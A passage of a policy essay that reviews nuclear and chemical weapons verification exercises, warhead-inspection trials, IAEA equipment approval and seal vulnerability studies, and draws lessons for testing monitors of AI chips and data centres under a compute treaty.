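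### Jordan, 2014

In November and December 2014, 40 inspectors searched an area of about 1,000 square kilometres beside the Dead Sea. They had 150 tonnes of equipment and used 15 of the 17 techniques that the treaty permits, compared with 10 in Kazakhstan. This time the invented state, Maridia, had innocent explanations for both main clues, attributing the tremor to an active fault and the xenon in the air to a factory making medical isotopes.

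The inspectors marked 29 places of interest and within ten days were concentrating on two, a hillside with a locked door and an old quarry. Maridia delayed the drilling machines for a few days and declared the quarry a restricted site. When an inspector touched a pipe on the hillside and its cap came off, the Maridians threatened to bar the team from the hillside. The team eventually drew gas from the soil at the quarry, where the scenario's writers had placed the explosion, and found two forms of radioactive xenon, along with argon-37. Maridia could argue that limestone explained the argon, but it had no good explanation for the xenon.

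Narrowing the search to a single site was a clear advance on 2008, although the two exercises weren't equally hard. The inspectors in Jordan had an explosion to find, while the earlier team in Kazakhstan had none and so no evidence of one to follow. The inspectors in Jordan also worked from tents in a car park and slept in a nearby hotel, whereas the camp in Kazakhstan was at least four hours' drive from the nearest town. The Jordan exercise therefore provides little evidence of whether the CTBTO could now run a remote camp in bad weather.

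Experts at the exercise told Mackby about new problems. Some inspectors missed obvious signs. The team underestimated travel times, took too few samples and did not study its data well enough to rule out unsuitable places beforehand. A high-resolution camera failed on an early flight and some radiation detectors malfunctioned. The experts linked these failures to the equipment having been stored in Vienna and not used enough. Rodents gnawed through cables almost every day, and some data was lost as a result.

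The experts' list doesn't support the claim by the CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, quoted in the organisation's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully* (2014), that it was now "absolutely hopeless" to try to hide a nuclear explosion. Walker's preliminary verdict was more careful, saying that the exercise had succeeded "on its own terms" and had improved on both 2008 and the build-up exercises. Neither of the big exercises included deep drilling, which can settle whether an explosion was nuclear by bringing up radioactive material from the site. In 2008 the organisers ruled it out because each hole would have cost several million dollars.

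### Namibia, 2026

The third exercise, twelve years after the second, ran from 10 October to 20 November 2026 in Namibia's Erongo region, with about 250 participants and 150 tonnes of equipment (Xinhua, *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise*, 2026). *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (Hartman, 2026) gives the search area as about 900 square kilometres. The CTBTO prepared with field activities from 2022 onwards, ending in a build-up exercise in Hungary in 2024.

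The Namibian site was a harder test in one respect, because it included the Rössing uranium mine and places where the soil is naturally rich in uranium. Inspectors would have had to separate planted clues from real background radiation. But the exercise was less realistic than the one in Jordan, where the organisers set off chemical explosions. Namib Times' *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight* (2026) reports that the Namibian scenario used artificially generated data, with no explosions and no nuclear material.

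No evaluation of the Namibia exercise appears to have come out by early December 2026. After Jordan, the CTBTO scheduled workshops for the following April and June and a plan of action for the end of the year, so a full assessment could easily take until late 2027. Until then, the exercise shows that the organisation can still assemble people and equipment on another continent, but not whether the inspectors now take enough samples or the equipment comes out of storage in working order. Open Nuclear Network's *Federica Petrucci Co-Authored a CTBTO Research Fellowship Paper* summarises a review that covered the first two exercises and recommended stronger logistics and data integration for Namibia, which suggests that the reviewers did not consider those problems solved.

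### Trials that shaped the rules

The test-ban exercises applied a treaty whose text was already settled, but negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention held their trials while they could still change the text. From the late 1980s, governments negotiating in Geneva ran national trial inspections. A government typically chose a chemical plant on its own territory, sent in a team to apply the draft rules, and reported the results to the other negotiators. The teams toured the plant, compared production records with what the plant had declared, and tried out sampling.

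The trials indicated that inspectors could check ordinary chemical plants, but companies worried about trade secrets, and a plant that switched between many products was harder to check than one that made a single chemical all year. Britain also practised a harder case, the challenge inspection, in which inspectors arrive because another state suspects a violation. It held these exercises at military sites that held many unrelated secrets.

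This experience helped shape the rules on "managed access" in the convention, which opened for signature in January 1993. A host may cover sensitive displays, log off computers or let inspectors choose only some rooms at random, but it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion by other means. The Arcanians and Maridians were exploiting similar provisions in the test-ban treaty. The chemical trials were weak evidence about whether inspections would catch cheating, because governments chose their own sites and wanted the inspections to go well. They were much better evidence about whether a factory could operate under the rules.

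The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, used trials to decide how far to trust a new technique called environmental sampling. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at a site the agency had been visiting, and the agency wanted a way to detect such work. In environmental sampling, inspectors wipe surfaces with a clean cloth, and laboratories search the cloth for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. The mix of isotopes (forms of an element that differ in weight) shows how the material was processed.

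Starting in 1993, the IAEA ran field trials of sampling in cooperating countries, at and around nuclear facilities whose activities it knew, so it could check whether the samples correctly showed what had happened there. Wipes taken inside or close to buildings proved the most useful. A stray particle carried in on an inspector's glove could contaminate a sample and lead to a false accusation, so the agency adopted sealed sampling kits and built a clean laboratory near Vienna. Routine sampling began in 1996.

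The IAEA's Model Additional Protocol of 1997, the standard agreement that gives inspectors wider access, postpones sampling across large regions until the agency's board has approved both the technique and the procedures. Inspectors can rely on the better-tested use of sampling in the meantime. A law on AI chips could likewise accept power readings as evidence of a site's size before it accepts them as evidence of what the chips compute.

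### When the players are not really cheating

All these trials differ from real inspections because the organisers choose the place and date, and nobody has a real violation to hide. A real inspection team would have six days to reach the country, whereas the CTBTO spent four years preparing for Jordan. Hosts also limit what inspectors may do. Kazakhstan refused to let the team take soil samples, so the control team had to invent laboratory results and then had difficulty matching them to the real measurements. The organisers also cut the inspection to 23 days in 2008 and 30 in 2014, out of a possible 130, which made the inspectors' work harder than in a real inspection.

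Wang, the chief inspector in Kazakhstan, called the scenario "very dubious". The organisers had told his team to look for signs of an explosion, but Arcania was actually hiding test preparations, which the treaty doesn't cover. He added that most nuclear-armed states still maintain their test sites, so inspectors could find similar equipment there even when no test was imminent. Walker replied that a real inspection might well find nothing, and that the team would still have to follow up every misleading clue.

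Walker's argument is the stronger one, at least for testing. If every exercise contained a violation, inspectors would learn to expect one, and nobody would discover how often they accuse an innocent state. The Kazakhstan exercise tested whether the team would make a false accusation, and the Jordan exercise tested whether it would miss a violation. Each question has had only one full-scale trial with published results, which is too few to estimate a false alarm rate or a detection probability.

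Malcolm Coxhead, who was leading the drafting of the inspection manual, said that a credible scenario had been harder to write than expected, and said of nuclear explosions that "we can't let one off for real". The organisers of the Jordan exercise partly addressed this by detonating three chemical explosions to create genuine seismic signals and adding radioactive gases to some samples before analysis. Some participants found the result more believable than the 2008 scenario. Because the scenario writers came from several nuclear-armed states, the story was also less likely to reflect only one country's idea of how to cheat.

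An earlier American and Russian exercise dealt with that last problem more directly. *Lessons Learned from the First U.S./Russian Federation Joint Tabletop Exercise* describes a 1998 rehearsal on paper in which each side took a turn writing the scenario and playing the inspected state, so inspectors had to deal with a story the other side had devised. A joint team did the evaluation. A tabletop exercise can't test instruments or how people perform when they are tired and working in the rain, but it is cheap enough for two rivals to repeat often.

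The players in these exercises do not have a real cheat's motives. In Kazakhstan and Jordan, they obstructed the inspectors skilfully, testing their patience and their knowledge of the treaty, but the inspectors had to find only what the organisers had thought to plant. Real cases can show how a method performs against someone with a motive to cheat. In 1992, before the IAEA's trials began, its samples from North Korea indicated that the country had separated plutonium more times than it had declared. Because North Korea had a strong motive to hide this, the result is stronger evidence of the technique's power than any number of wipes from a cooperative laboratory.

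Nuclear inspection exercises have to use simulated signals because nobody can set off a weapon to train inspectors. An exercise at a data centre could avoid this problem. The host can lawfully run a real training job and leave it out of its declaration, so inspectors would be looking for the violation itself. The choice of site would remain a weakness, because a company that volunteers a well-run building and knows the date months ahead can put its records in order and have its best engineers on duty.

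## What evidence does the inspected party need?

The players who kept cameras off the inspectors' helicopter in Kazakhstan were role-playing, but real hosts also fear that inspection equipment will reveal their secrets, and they can block a verification scheme before anyone takes a measurement. Inspectors therefore need to authenticate any equipment on the site, and the host needs to certify it. Engineers working on nuclear warhead verification have struggled to meet both requirements since the 1960s.

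Warheads are hard to inspect because the features that would prove one genuine are largely those its owner must hide. Mayhew and colleagues explain that plutonium and highly enriched uranium emit neutrons and gamma rays, which a detector can pick up from a few metres away. Other parts of the weapon absorb or distort some of this radiation, so the pattern that reaches the detector gives some information about how the weapon is built. The distortion can also help a cheat by making a real warhead harder to tell from an imitation containing some other radioactive material.

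### Two sides and one machine

Suppose the two sides agree to put a detector next to a warhead. If the inspectors bring it, the host will want to take it apart to look for a hidden memory or transmitter and to make sure it can't cause a spark near high explosives. While the host has it, the inspectors can't be sure nobody is altering it. If the host supplies the detector instead, the inspectors have to worry that someone built in a way to make it show "pass" on command.

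The conflict gets worse after the measurement. The detector may now hold secret data, so the host will probably never let it leave the building, which would prevent the inspectors from examining the machine they relied on. A full log of the raw readings would be the best proof that the detector worked properly, but the host can't release that either.

Building several identical copies solves part of the problem. Suppose the host supplies ten detectors, and the inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and take five of the others home to dismantle. If the host rigs one copy, there is a 10 per cent chance that the inspectors use it and a 50 per cent chance that they dismantle it and find the rigging. Rigging two copies doesn't improve the host's odds, because the chance that the inspectors use one and leave the other unexamined is just under 9 per cent (2/10 × 4/9). The calculation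 assumes that dismantling would expose the rigging. It also ignores any flaw that all ten copies share, such as a weakness in a chip from a single factory.

Engineers usually protect the host with an information barrier, typically a detector and a small computer in a sealed box with a red light and a green light on the outside. Some barriers process detailed readings and then discard them, while others use a sensor too coarse to record design details.

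The box needs a rule for choosing which light to show. Under an attribute rule, the parties agree on ranges for a few measured properties, for example that the object contains plutonium and that the plutonium exceeds a certain mass. Mayhew and colleagues note that the width of these ranges is a compromise, because narrow ranges reveal more about the weapon and wide ones are easier to fool. Under a template rule, the box compares each object with a stored measurement of a reference warhead and shows only whether they match. The parties don't have to agree on numbers, but the inspectors need a reason to believe that the reference warhead was real. One solution is to choose it at random from the declared stockpile.

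Even a single light reveals some information. If inspectors could change the mass threshold and measure again, each result would halve the range of possible masses, and ten results would narrow it to about a thousandth (1/1,024). The parties therefore have to fix the thresholds and the number of measurements beforehand. The barrier also makes authentication harder because it hides the readings that inspectors would otherwise use to check the box.

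### Early trials with real weapons

The United States ran into these problems in its first serious trial. Project Cloud Gap was a joint effort by the Department of Defense and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to find out whether possible arms control measures were technically feasible, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP*. It culminated in the summer of 1967 in Field Test 34 (FT-34), a rehearsal of the verified destruction of nuclear weapons. The government was then proposing to halt production of nuclear material for weapons.

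Inspectors watched the dismantlement, took radiation readings and examined X-ray plates, and laboratories analysed the nuclear material that came out. Some of the objects were decoys. Aftergood, in *Once Upon a Time the US Led the World*, reports that the test exposed weaknesses in the protection of classified information and in the inspectors' ability to tell real weapons from decoys, although the final report suggested ways to reduce both. Plant (2019), in *The Disarmament Laboratory*, concludes from that report that the host would almost certainly have to disclose something about a warhead's design for inspectors to be confident that they were watching a real one being dismantled.

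FT-34 is unusually good evidence about leakage because it used real weapons, but weaker evidence about how a rival would behave, since Americans played both sides. The Atomic Energy Commission's internal memo *Project Cloud Gap* (1967) records that staff at the commission, which ran the weapons plants, expected the test to be "of doubtful value". The test report remained classified until a freedom-of-information request led to the release of most of it. Von Hippel (1990) published a short summary in *The 1969 ACDA Study on Warhead Development*, two decades after the work it might have guided.

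The next well-known trial took place on 5 July 1989 aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, off Yalta. Washington and Moscow disagreed about whether anyone could verify a limit on nuclear cruise missiles at sea, and the Soviet government let scientists from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, bring radiation detectors onto the ship. Neither government had knowingly let outsiders bring a high-resolution gamma-ray detector so close to one of its warheads before. Readings on the launch tube showed uranium-235 and plutonium-239, and the scientists judged that they could probably have identified both from four metres away. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 2009) describes how the Soviet Navy detected the same warhead with a neutron detector carried by a helicopter.

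The American scientists also concluded that inspections of this kind did not reveal details of a weapon's design. This was useful evidence for the host side, although it came from one type of missile and the Soviet authorities had chosen what to show. Detection was easy because the launcher stood unshielded above the deck and the owner wanted the visitors to find the warhead. Two years later, the START treaty on long-range weapons left nuclear cruise missiles at sea to separate declarations without inspections.

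### The Trilateral Initiative

By the mid-1990s the United States and Russia had surplus weapons plutonium and uranium, and they were willing in principle to let the International Atomic Energy Agency verify that it was not used in weapons again. Some of the material was still in classified shapes, and the agency's inspectors came from all over the world. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to help other states acquire nuclear weapons, so an accidental disclosure to inspectors could have broken international law as well as secrecy rules.

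From 1996 to 2002 the three parties worked out legal terms and a measuring system that checked agreed attributes of the material behind an information barrier. Mayhew and colleagues call the system the project's most notable contribution. They report that it got only as far as possible approaches for plutonium, and that the initiative ended when political support faded, before the parties had settled how to authenticate the equipment or what would count as permanently removing material from military use. Authentication was the harder half of the double requirement, as one would expect with equipment designed mainly to protect its owner's secrets.

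### Rehearsals led by Britain, France and Germany

Britain offered in 2005 to study the problem with any state that had no nuclear weapons. Norway accepted, and their joint work began in 2007. Both governments faced scrutiny over whether Norway might learn something the Non-Proliferation Treaty barred it from knowing, and Plant writes that the main progress in the first few years was in mutual understanding. In the first exercises, held in Norway, the two countries swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear power and British specialists playing the inspectors. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium.

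A more realistic exercise followed in December 2010, inside a real facility in Britain. Norwegian participants later described it as a turning point because it convinced them that the security problems their British colleagues kept raising were genuine. It did more to change their minds than several years of explanation. This matters for a method that needs the host's consent, because inspectors who think a host's objections are excuses will ask for access that the host can't give.

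The two countries also built an information barrier. The early version could only detect a radiation source under controlled conditions. In 2016 they published the complete design of a later version, with its software and performance data, so that anyone could look for faults. They described it as a research tool that was not ready for operational use. According to Plant, the main difficulty was designing and building equipment that both parties could trust, rather than detecting nuclear material.

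Britain's work with the United States went further, with much less publicity. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control* (2017) covers fifteen years of it, including joint measurements and exercises in managed access. In 2011 the two countries rehearsed a monitored dismantlement at Burghfield, a working British nuclear weapons plant, using a detailed mock-up that contained real nuclear material and simulated explosives. The equipment and surroundings were very realistic, but a leak would have mattered far less than one to Russia, because a 1958 agreement already lets the two countries share nuclear secrets.

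In October 2017 the United States, Britain, Norway and Sweden held the two-week LETTERPRESS exercise at RAF Honington, a former nuclear weapons base in England. It dealt with withdrawing warheads from deployment, which a near-term treaty would be more likely to require than the dismantlement covered in the earlier British exercises. The players handled the cases and containers of a retired British bomb in the buildings where the air force had once kept such weapons. *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (Benz, Allen and colleagues, 2019) reports that the multinational inspection team succeeded within the game and that states with and without nuclear weapons both contributed.

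That favourable verdict comes from people who helped to run the exercise, and outsiders have had little evidence to check it against. By 2019 the partners had given only general briefings, whereas Britain and Norway had published detailed reports on their exercises. Plant also noticed that the partners had first promised a "model verification protocol" but by 2018 were offering "model verification strategies", which commit governments to less.

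France and Germany rehearsed the dismantling of a nuclear warhead under inspection in two exercises called NuDiVe, at the Jülich research centre in Germany in 2019 and 2022. A multinational team of inspectors checked the dismantlement room, monitored its exits with radiation detectors while the host's staff worked out of sight, and then checked what came out. The inspectors had to confirm that nobody had secretly removed nuclear material, without seeing inside the weapon. The procedures proved workable for the team. The warhead was a mock-up, so the host had no real secrets to protect, and the exercises could not show whether a nuclear power would accept the same arrangements for a real one.

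### Why no treaty has used them

According to Mayhew and colleagues, some systems for confirming that an object is a warhead are fairly mature, but no treaty has used one, mainly because no treaty has needed to. The agreements between Washington and Moscow limited missiles, submarines and bombers, and used counting rules for the warheads on them. Stored warheads could not take part in a surprise attack, so the negotiators left them out.

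New START, the last of these treaties, expired this year with nothing to replace it. Its inspectors carried radiation detectors, but Plant notes that these were fairly crude and that the inspectors used them only to confirm the absence of a radiation source. This check suits both sides, since an object with no nuclear material has no warhead design to hide. Writers of a treaty on AI compute could also start with claims that can be proved without revealing much.

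The small research budget also suggests a political motive. Plant estimates that Britain spent £2 million to £3 million a year on this research, less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the planned spending on nuclear weapons, which was more than £40 billion over a decade. Plant suspects that diplomacy shaped the research programme more than any plan to use the results, and observes that Britain was happier discussing the dismantlement of warheads, a distant prospect, than work that began to look like a real commitment.

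The obstacles were technical as well as political. Authentication was unsolved when the Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002, and the British and Norwegian researchers still considered trust in the equipment their central problem in 2015. If the United States and Russia had wanted a warhead treaty in those years, they would have had to wait or accept a device that one side couldn't fully check. They would probably have paid to finish the work. Without a treaty, nobody had to decide how much assurance was enough or fund the last stage of engineering.

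One programme from the same period did go into operation. Starting in 1993, Russia diluted highly enriched uranium from its weapons and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel, and American monitors checked the process using documents, measurements and continuous monitoring equipment. Both governments wanted the deal, and the monitors had an easier task than warhead inspectors because they tracked uranium and did not have to confirm a weapon's design.

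*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes from the nuclear record that states should prepare early. It recommends developing ways to check hardware that protect privacy at an acceptable price, and building a partial verification system that states could complete quickly once they wanted to. The warhead trials only partly support this advice, because they show that preparation without a committed user can stall for decades just short of a usable system.

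### What a data centre owner has to lose

The owner of an AI data centre has several kinds of secrets to protect, some of which belong to others. Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them and has enough chips can run the model. Training methods can be as valuable as the weights and take up far less storage space. Customer data comes from third parties who never agreed to an inspection. National computing capacity is also sensitive, but keeping it secret is more the state's concern than a company's.

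These secrets need different protection because they differ so much in size. If a monitoring device could send out only 1,000 bits a second, it would need about 250 years to leak a model with a trillion one-byte weights. A narrow, well-guarded output is therefore almost enough by itself to protect the weights, but it does very little to protect a training method that fits on one page or a figure such as the number of working chips in a country.

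*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article for the defence website War on the Rocks, lists what an analyst might deduce from harmless-looking compliance records. A series of summary reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing base is. The analyst might also learn how quickly the country could mobilise its chips and which sites do national security work. Satellite images, power data and job advertisements make each inference easier.

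The nuclear comparison is weakest on this point. An inspector needs to measure a warhead only a few times, so a red or green light reveals very little. A compute monitor would report on the same building every day for years, and a long series of results can expose patterns that a single result would not.

Like warhead inspection, compute verification needs a device that satisfies both sides. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an account of the reference architecture in Cankaya's working paper, describes equipment that the verifier can trust to make an accurate disclosure in an agreed format and the inspected party can trust to reveal nothing more. The design tries to avoid the problem of a flaw common to every copy. Because the system repeats and cross-checks computations, both sides don't have to trust the same digital chip. They need to trust only simple analogue parts, which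 both can inspect, and physical monitoring of the site.

Cankaya and colleagues apply the idea to the network taps that fingerprint a data centre's traffic. Their design is schematic, so there are no measurements yet of what a working device would leak. A good fingerprint conceals the content of a message, but a complete list of fingerprints could still reveal roughly how much data passed and when, unless the design hides that too.

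Host certification also covers ordinary damage. The design includes active taps, which handle the signal themselves, so a faulty tap could cut a connection the owner needs. If a large site had 1,000 of these taps and each failed once in ten years on average, staff would face about two failures a week. An owner could reasonably ask for reliability records before asking about espionage.

### Filterability and how to test for leaks

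Daley proposes a requirement called filterability, which means that monitoring should separate evidence of compliance from everything else the monitor might learn. Technology and institutions should enforce this separation, rather than a promise by inspectors to ignore what they see. The inspected party should also be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. Daley's test case is an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a set size. He concedes that nobody knows whether compute monitoring could meet the requirement against a state adversary.

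To show filterability, the technical body running the system would first state whom it is guarding against and what each mechanism can reveal beyond the claim. It would then test whether information leaks when someone asks many questions and combines the answers with other information. It would also limit how long anyone keeps the data and give the inspected party records to audit. Some leakage would remain, and the agreement could not control what national intelligence agencies deduce from their own sources.

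Daley points to recent work on "minimal disclosure", which demonstrated a method for measuring and reducing leakage in six bounded verification tasks. This is useful evidence that researchers can measure leakage, so a host could ask for a figure instead of an assurance. But Daley cautions that the work does not establish filterability for a whole regime facing a hostile state. Unlike a bounded task, which has a fixed question and a fixed set of outputs, a treaty would produce outputs for years, and its analysts could store them until better software was available.

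A simple leakage test shows why those conditions matter. Suppose analysts have to guess which of four methods a laboratory used for each of 100 training runs. Random guessing would give about 25 correct answers. If analysts who see the monitor's output get 40, the output is almost certainly leaking something about the method. If they get 26, the host has learned only that these analysts could not identify the method with this much data and today's tools. To learn much about leakage under a treaty, the testers would have to repeat the exercise with a year of output, and again with satellite images and power records available to the analysts.

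Researchers are working on several of the technologies such a regime would need. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers on producing trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them. One topic was zero-knowledge proofs, which can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Mayhew and colleagues see promise in the same approach for warheads, but warn that its complexity could hinder practical use and that government negotiators don't know it well. A host's security officers may also struggle with it, since they would have to approve a device whose safety rests on mathematics they can't check themselves.

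Data centres can be tested more openly than warheads. A host can run an openly published model with invented customers, let testers try to infer hidden details from the monitor's output, and then reveal those details so that both sides can check the guesses. Britain and Norway had to use cobalt because no nuclear power could have revealed a real weapon's details in this way. A test with an open model would not show whether a company would accept the monitor beside its most valuable system. That would require a company to run a pilot on its own secret work, and its cloud provider and customers might each want to approve the equipment too.

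## How should a method be tested against cheating?

A host that has approved a monitor may still try to defeat it. The warhead researchers never had to solve this problem in practice, because no treaty put their equipment in a rival's building. The IAEA has faced it for decades, because its cameras, seals and radiation detectors spend months inside nuclear plants, often with no inspector present. *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (IAEA, 2011) reports that in 2009 the agency had 1,133 surveillance cameras in place and its staff removed and checked 19,662 seals.

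### How the IAEA approves equipment

Safeguards are the International Atomic Energy Agency's measures for checking that states have declared their nuclear material correctly and completely. *Cybersecurity for Safeguards*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the US by Haddal, DeLand and colleagues, follows a safeguards instrument from its first specification to its retirement. It notes that most organisations can relax their precautions a little once a device is in use, because they control access to it, but the agency can't.

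The process starts with written requirements. Member state support programmes then do much of the development. Through these programmes, of which there were 22 in January 2022, governments supply the agency with technology, money and experts. The developers build a prototype and try it in a working nuclear facility, where they learn whether inspectors can use it, whether it disrupts the plant and what the operator objects to. They revise the design and try again. As the design matures, specialists from a different support programme conduct a vulnerability review, in which they look for ways to defeat the instrument.

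The agency then decides whether to authorise the instrument for routine use. Before authorising it, the agency wants proof that the instrument meets the requirements, an assessment of its vulnerability, data security, usability and expected reliability, and proper documentation and training. After authorisation, staff in Vienna still test each system before they install it. For equipment that works unattended, this trial typically lasts 90 days, the usual gap between inspectors' visits.

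According to *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (2010), a paper from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, the agency will not deploy an instrument without a positive vulnerability review, so a negative one at the end can waste years of work. The paper favours involving the assessors from the earliest design stage, as the General Physics Institute in Moscow suggested in 1998. Early involvement costs more and delays deployment. It also gives the assessors a stake in the design, which is a good reason to have one team advise the designers and another do the final review.

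A method can also be put into use before testing is finished. The IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023* describes a laser curtain that detects movement into a closed area. The agency had provisionally authorised it and installed it at the Atucha-1 reactor in Argentina while tests continued in Belgium and Germany.

This process is slow. A scanner for nuclear waste reached the IAEA in 2016–2017 and was still waiting for authorisation when the agency published its plans for 2022 and 2023. A data centre could replace its chips more than once in that time. The standard metal seal dates from the 1960s, and Enders, Baird and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* that any replacement has to balance cost, security and usability. In 2020 the IAEA asked companies and individuals for proposals. It later made a few seals of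 a new design for early use and planned to expand their use from 2023.

Haddal and colleagues also recommend a new vulnerability review after any modification. For AI hardware, that would include every software update to a chip or monitor, which would keep reviewers permanently busy. But a single unreviewed update could invalidate the entire previous review. The parties could agree in advance that any change to the parts that measure, sign or transmit evidence requires a new review, and that other changes require only a notice.

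### Why a maker's confidence is weak evidence

A tamper-indicating seal is meant to show that somebody has been in a container, not to keep people out. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory defeated all 79 of the seals they examined for *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, and DC Velocity's *it's in the way that you use it* reports that the laboratory went on to defeat every seal it examined, more than 200 in all.

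Some of the 79 seals were already in use, or under consideration, for nuclear security and arms control. Price was a poor guide to security. The researchers also thought that small, cheap changes would greatly improve many of the seals, which is probably the most useful finding for judging a maker's assurances. If they were right, the makers had either not looked for weaknesses or not known how to find them. Designers test a product against the attacks they have thought of, which they have already designed it to resist.

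The seals still had some value. DC Velocity reports the laboratory's view that the type of seal matters less than how people use it. The IAEA treats seals and cameras as a backup to its own measurements and accounts of nuclear material, so a cheat there has to defeat several checks at once. But the results are a strong reason to discount a builder's statement that its own tests found no problems.

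AI verification has had little of this outside scrutiny. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around both the security features inside chips and the monitoring devices attached to them until research advances substantially. The options they list for organising red teaming include companies, intelligence agencies and a contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

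### Two civilian yardsticks

Buyers of ordinary security products can't test everything themselves, so they rely on certificates from outside laboratories. Two schemes matter most here.

FIPS 140-3 is the US and Canadian government standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that holds secret keys and uses them to encrypt or sign data. Attestation depends on such a module because a signed report can be trusted only if the signing key is protected. The standard has four levels. Level 1 requires approved algorithms but no special physical protection. At level 2, tampering must leave signs, and at level 3 the module must detect certain intrusions and respond, for instance by erasing its keys. Level 4 adds protection around the whole module and against abnormal voltage and temperature, for use in unguarded places.

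These levels track attacker effort only loosely because they describe protections rather than the hours or money needed to beat them. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, measures effort directly. The maker writes a security target, which lists the threats, the product's defences and the assumptions about its surroundings. Evaluators then look for attacks and score each one on the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it and equipment required, giving more points to more demanding attacks. The lowest-scoring attack determines whether the product resists attackers of basic, enhanced-basic, moderate or high ability.

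The same imaginary attack gets a very different score when the attacker owns the building:

| What the attack needs | Outsider | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Up to two weeks of work | 2 | 2 |
| One expert | 6 | 6 |
| Only public information about the product | 0 | 0 |
| Specialised equipment | 4 | 4 |
| Access to the device | 10 (difficult) | 0 (unlimited) |
| Total | 22 | 12 |

On the scheme's general scale, a product whose easiest attack scores 22 resists attackers of moderate ability. If that score drops to 12, the unchanged product resists only attackers of basic ability.

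Many security targets assume that the buyer keeps the product in a secure room and employs trustworthy administrators. The inspected state or company controls the room and employs the administrators of a compute monitor, so the certificate would depend on conditions that don't hold. Smartcards are a partial exception, because evaluators assume that the attacker has the card in hand. Smartcard evaluation methods are probably the best available starting point for verification hardware, but evaluators designed them more for a well-equipped criminal than for a government that may also have influence over the factory and the delivery company.

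A certificate also applies to one version of a product in a stated configuration. FIPS 140-3 covers the cryptographic module but not the instrument around it, so a certified module would sign a false power reading just as securely as a true one. Between rival states, who issues the certificate is also a problem. The National Security Agency runs the American side of the Common Criteria, and China does not belong to the arrangement under which countries recognise one another's certificates. A domestic regulator could reasonably require a certificate as a minimum, but a treaty partner would still want to do its own testing.

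### Which cheat is the test for?

Ansari's three tiers of attacker differ in what they could do to a chip they possess. Commercial firms would mostly try to change the software or disguise their workloads. Protections such as signed firmware can counter much of this in principle, and some high-end chips already have them. But manufacturers designed these protections for cloud customers who share a machine, and they don't protect the chip's own operation from physical attack.

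Well-resourced groups outside government could physically attack selected devices with commercially available equipment. One prominent proposal would scatter thousands of tiny security circuits across each chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. Ansari doubts that this leaves enough room for the defences against physical attack that makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found necessary.

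Nation states could take a chip apart and alter it, but altering thousands one at a time would cost too much even for them. Ansari therefore worries more about a state compromising a whole production run by interfering with the chips' design or manufacture.

Ansari concludes that verification hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof. Cheating only has to cost firms and private groups more than complying. If a state interferes, the interference has to leave traces that inspectors can find later. This standard is called tamper-evidence, and it is roughly how the IAEA works. The argument is persuasive if, as Cankaya assumes, the state needs its cheating to stay secret. It also spares engineers from promising tamper-proof hardware, which nobody knows how to build.

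But tamper-evidence is hard to achieve. The seals that failed at Los Alamos were designed to show tampering. A method that relies on traces therefore needs a test in which skilled people try to tamper with some units without leaving a trace, and inspectors who don't know which units were touched try to identify them. Inspectors also have to open the chips in time, since a trace is of no use if it is found only after the forbidden model is finished.

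Compromise at the factory is even harder to detect, because it can put the same flaw in every copy of the chip. Inspectors would need to compare a scan of the chip with a trusted design, which Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved research problems.

### What makes a red-team result informative

The parties should agree on the threat model before testing starts. Daley points to the long argument over a nuclear test ban, in which opponents stressed assumptions that made it look easy to muffle an explosion in a cavity, while supporters stressed the practical difficulties. Neither side's standard followed from the science alone. Without an agreed model, critics can respond to a passed test by imagining a more capable cheat, and the builder can dismiss a failed one by calling the attacker unrealistic. A usable threat model might describe a state that has the monitor in its own building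 for 90 days at a time, owns spare copies and has the full design documents, but can't alter the factory's output.

The red team's time, money and access should then match that description. If inspectors visit every 90 days, the host has 90 days alone with the equipment, and it can practise on a copy for as long as it likes. A two-week test on a single unit simulates a much weaker opponent. The red team should also have the design documents, even if the real cheat might not. A security service may well steal them, and a team that has to work out the design for itself has less time and money left to look for the method's weak points.

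Independent red teams are hard to arrange. A company that hires its own red team can pick an easy one or exclude the most delicate component from testing, which is why Daley asks for disclosed funding and independent replication. Government teams have the opposite conflict of interest. A state that expects to be inspected has a reason to hide any weakness it finds in the equipment and use it later. A government team's report that it defeated the method is therefore excellent evidence, but a report that it failed to do so is close to worthless by itself. The two rival states could each send a team, alongside one from a country with less at stake, and the sponsor could pay a substantial bonus for every weakness reported.

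A successful attack shows that a weakness exists, but the time and resources it requires still matter. An attack that needs six undisturbed months is much less worrying if inspectors visit every week. If an attack fails, that shows only that the testers did not find a way in with the time and access they had.

If a monitor has a serious flaw that a competent team would take six months on average to find, a two-week test will miss it about 93 per cent of the time, assuming the chance of discovery is the same each week (an exponential distribution). A year-long test would miss it about 14 per cent of the time. A flawless monitor would always pass, so passing a two-week test is only weak evidence that a monitor has no such flaw. When a report says "the red team found no way to defeat the system", readers can't judge how strong that evidence is unless they also know how many weeks the test lasted.

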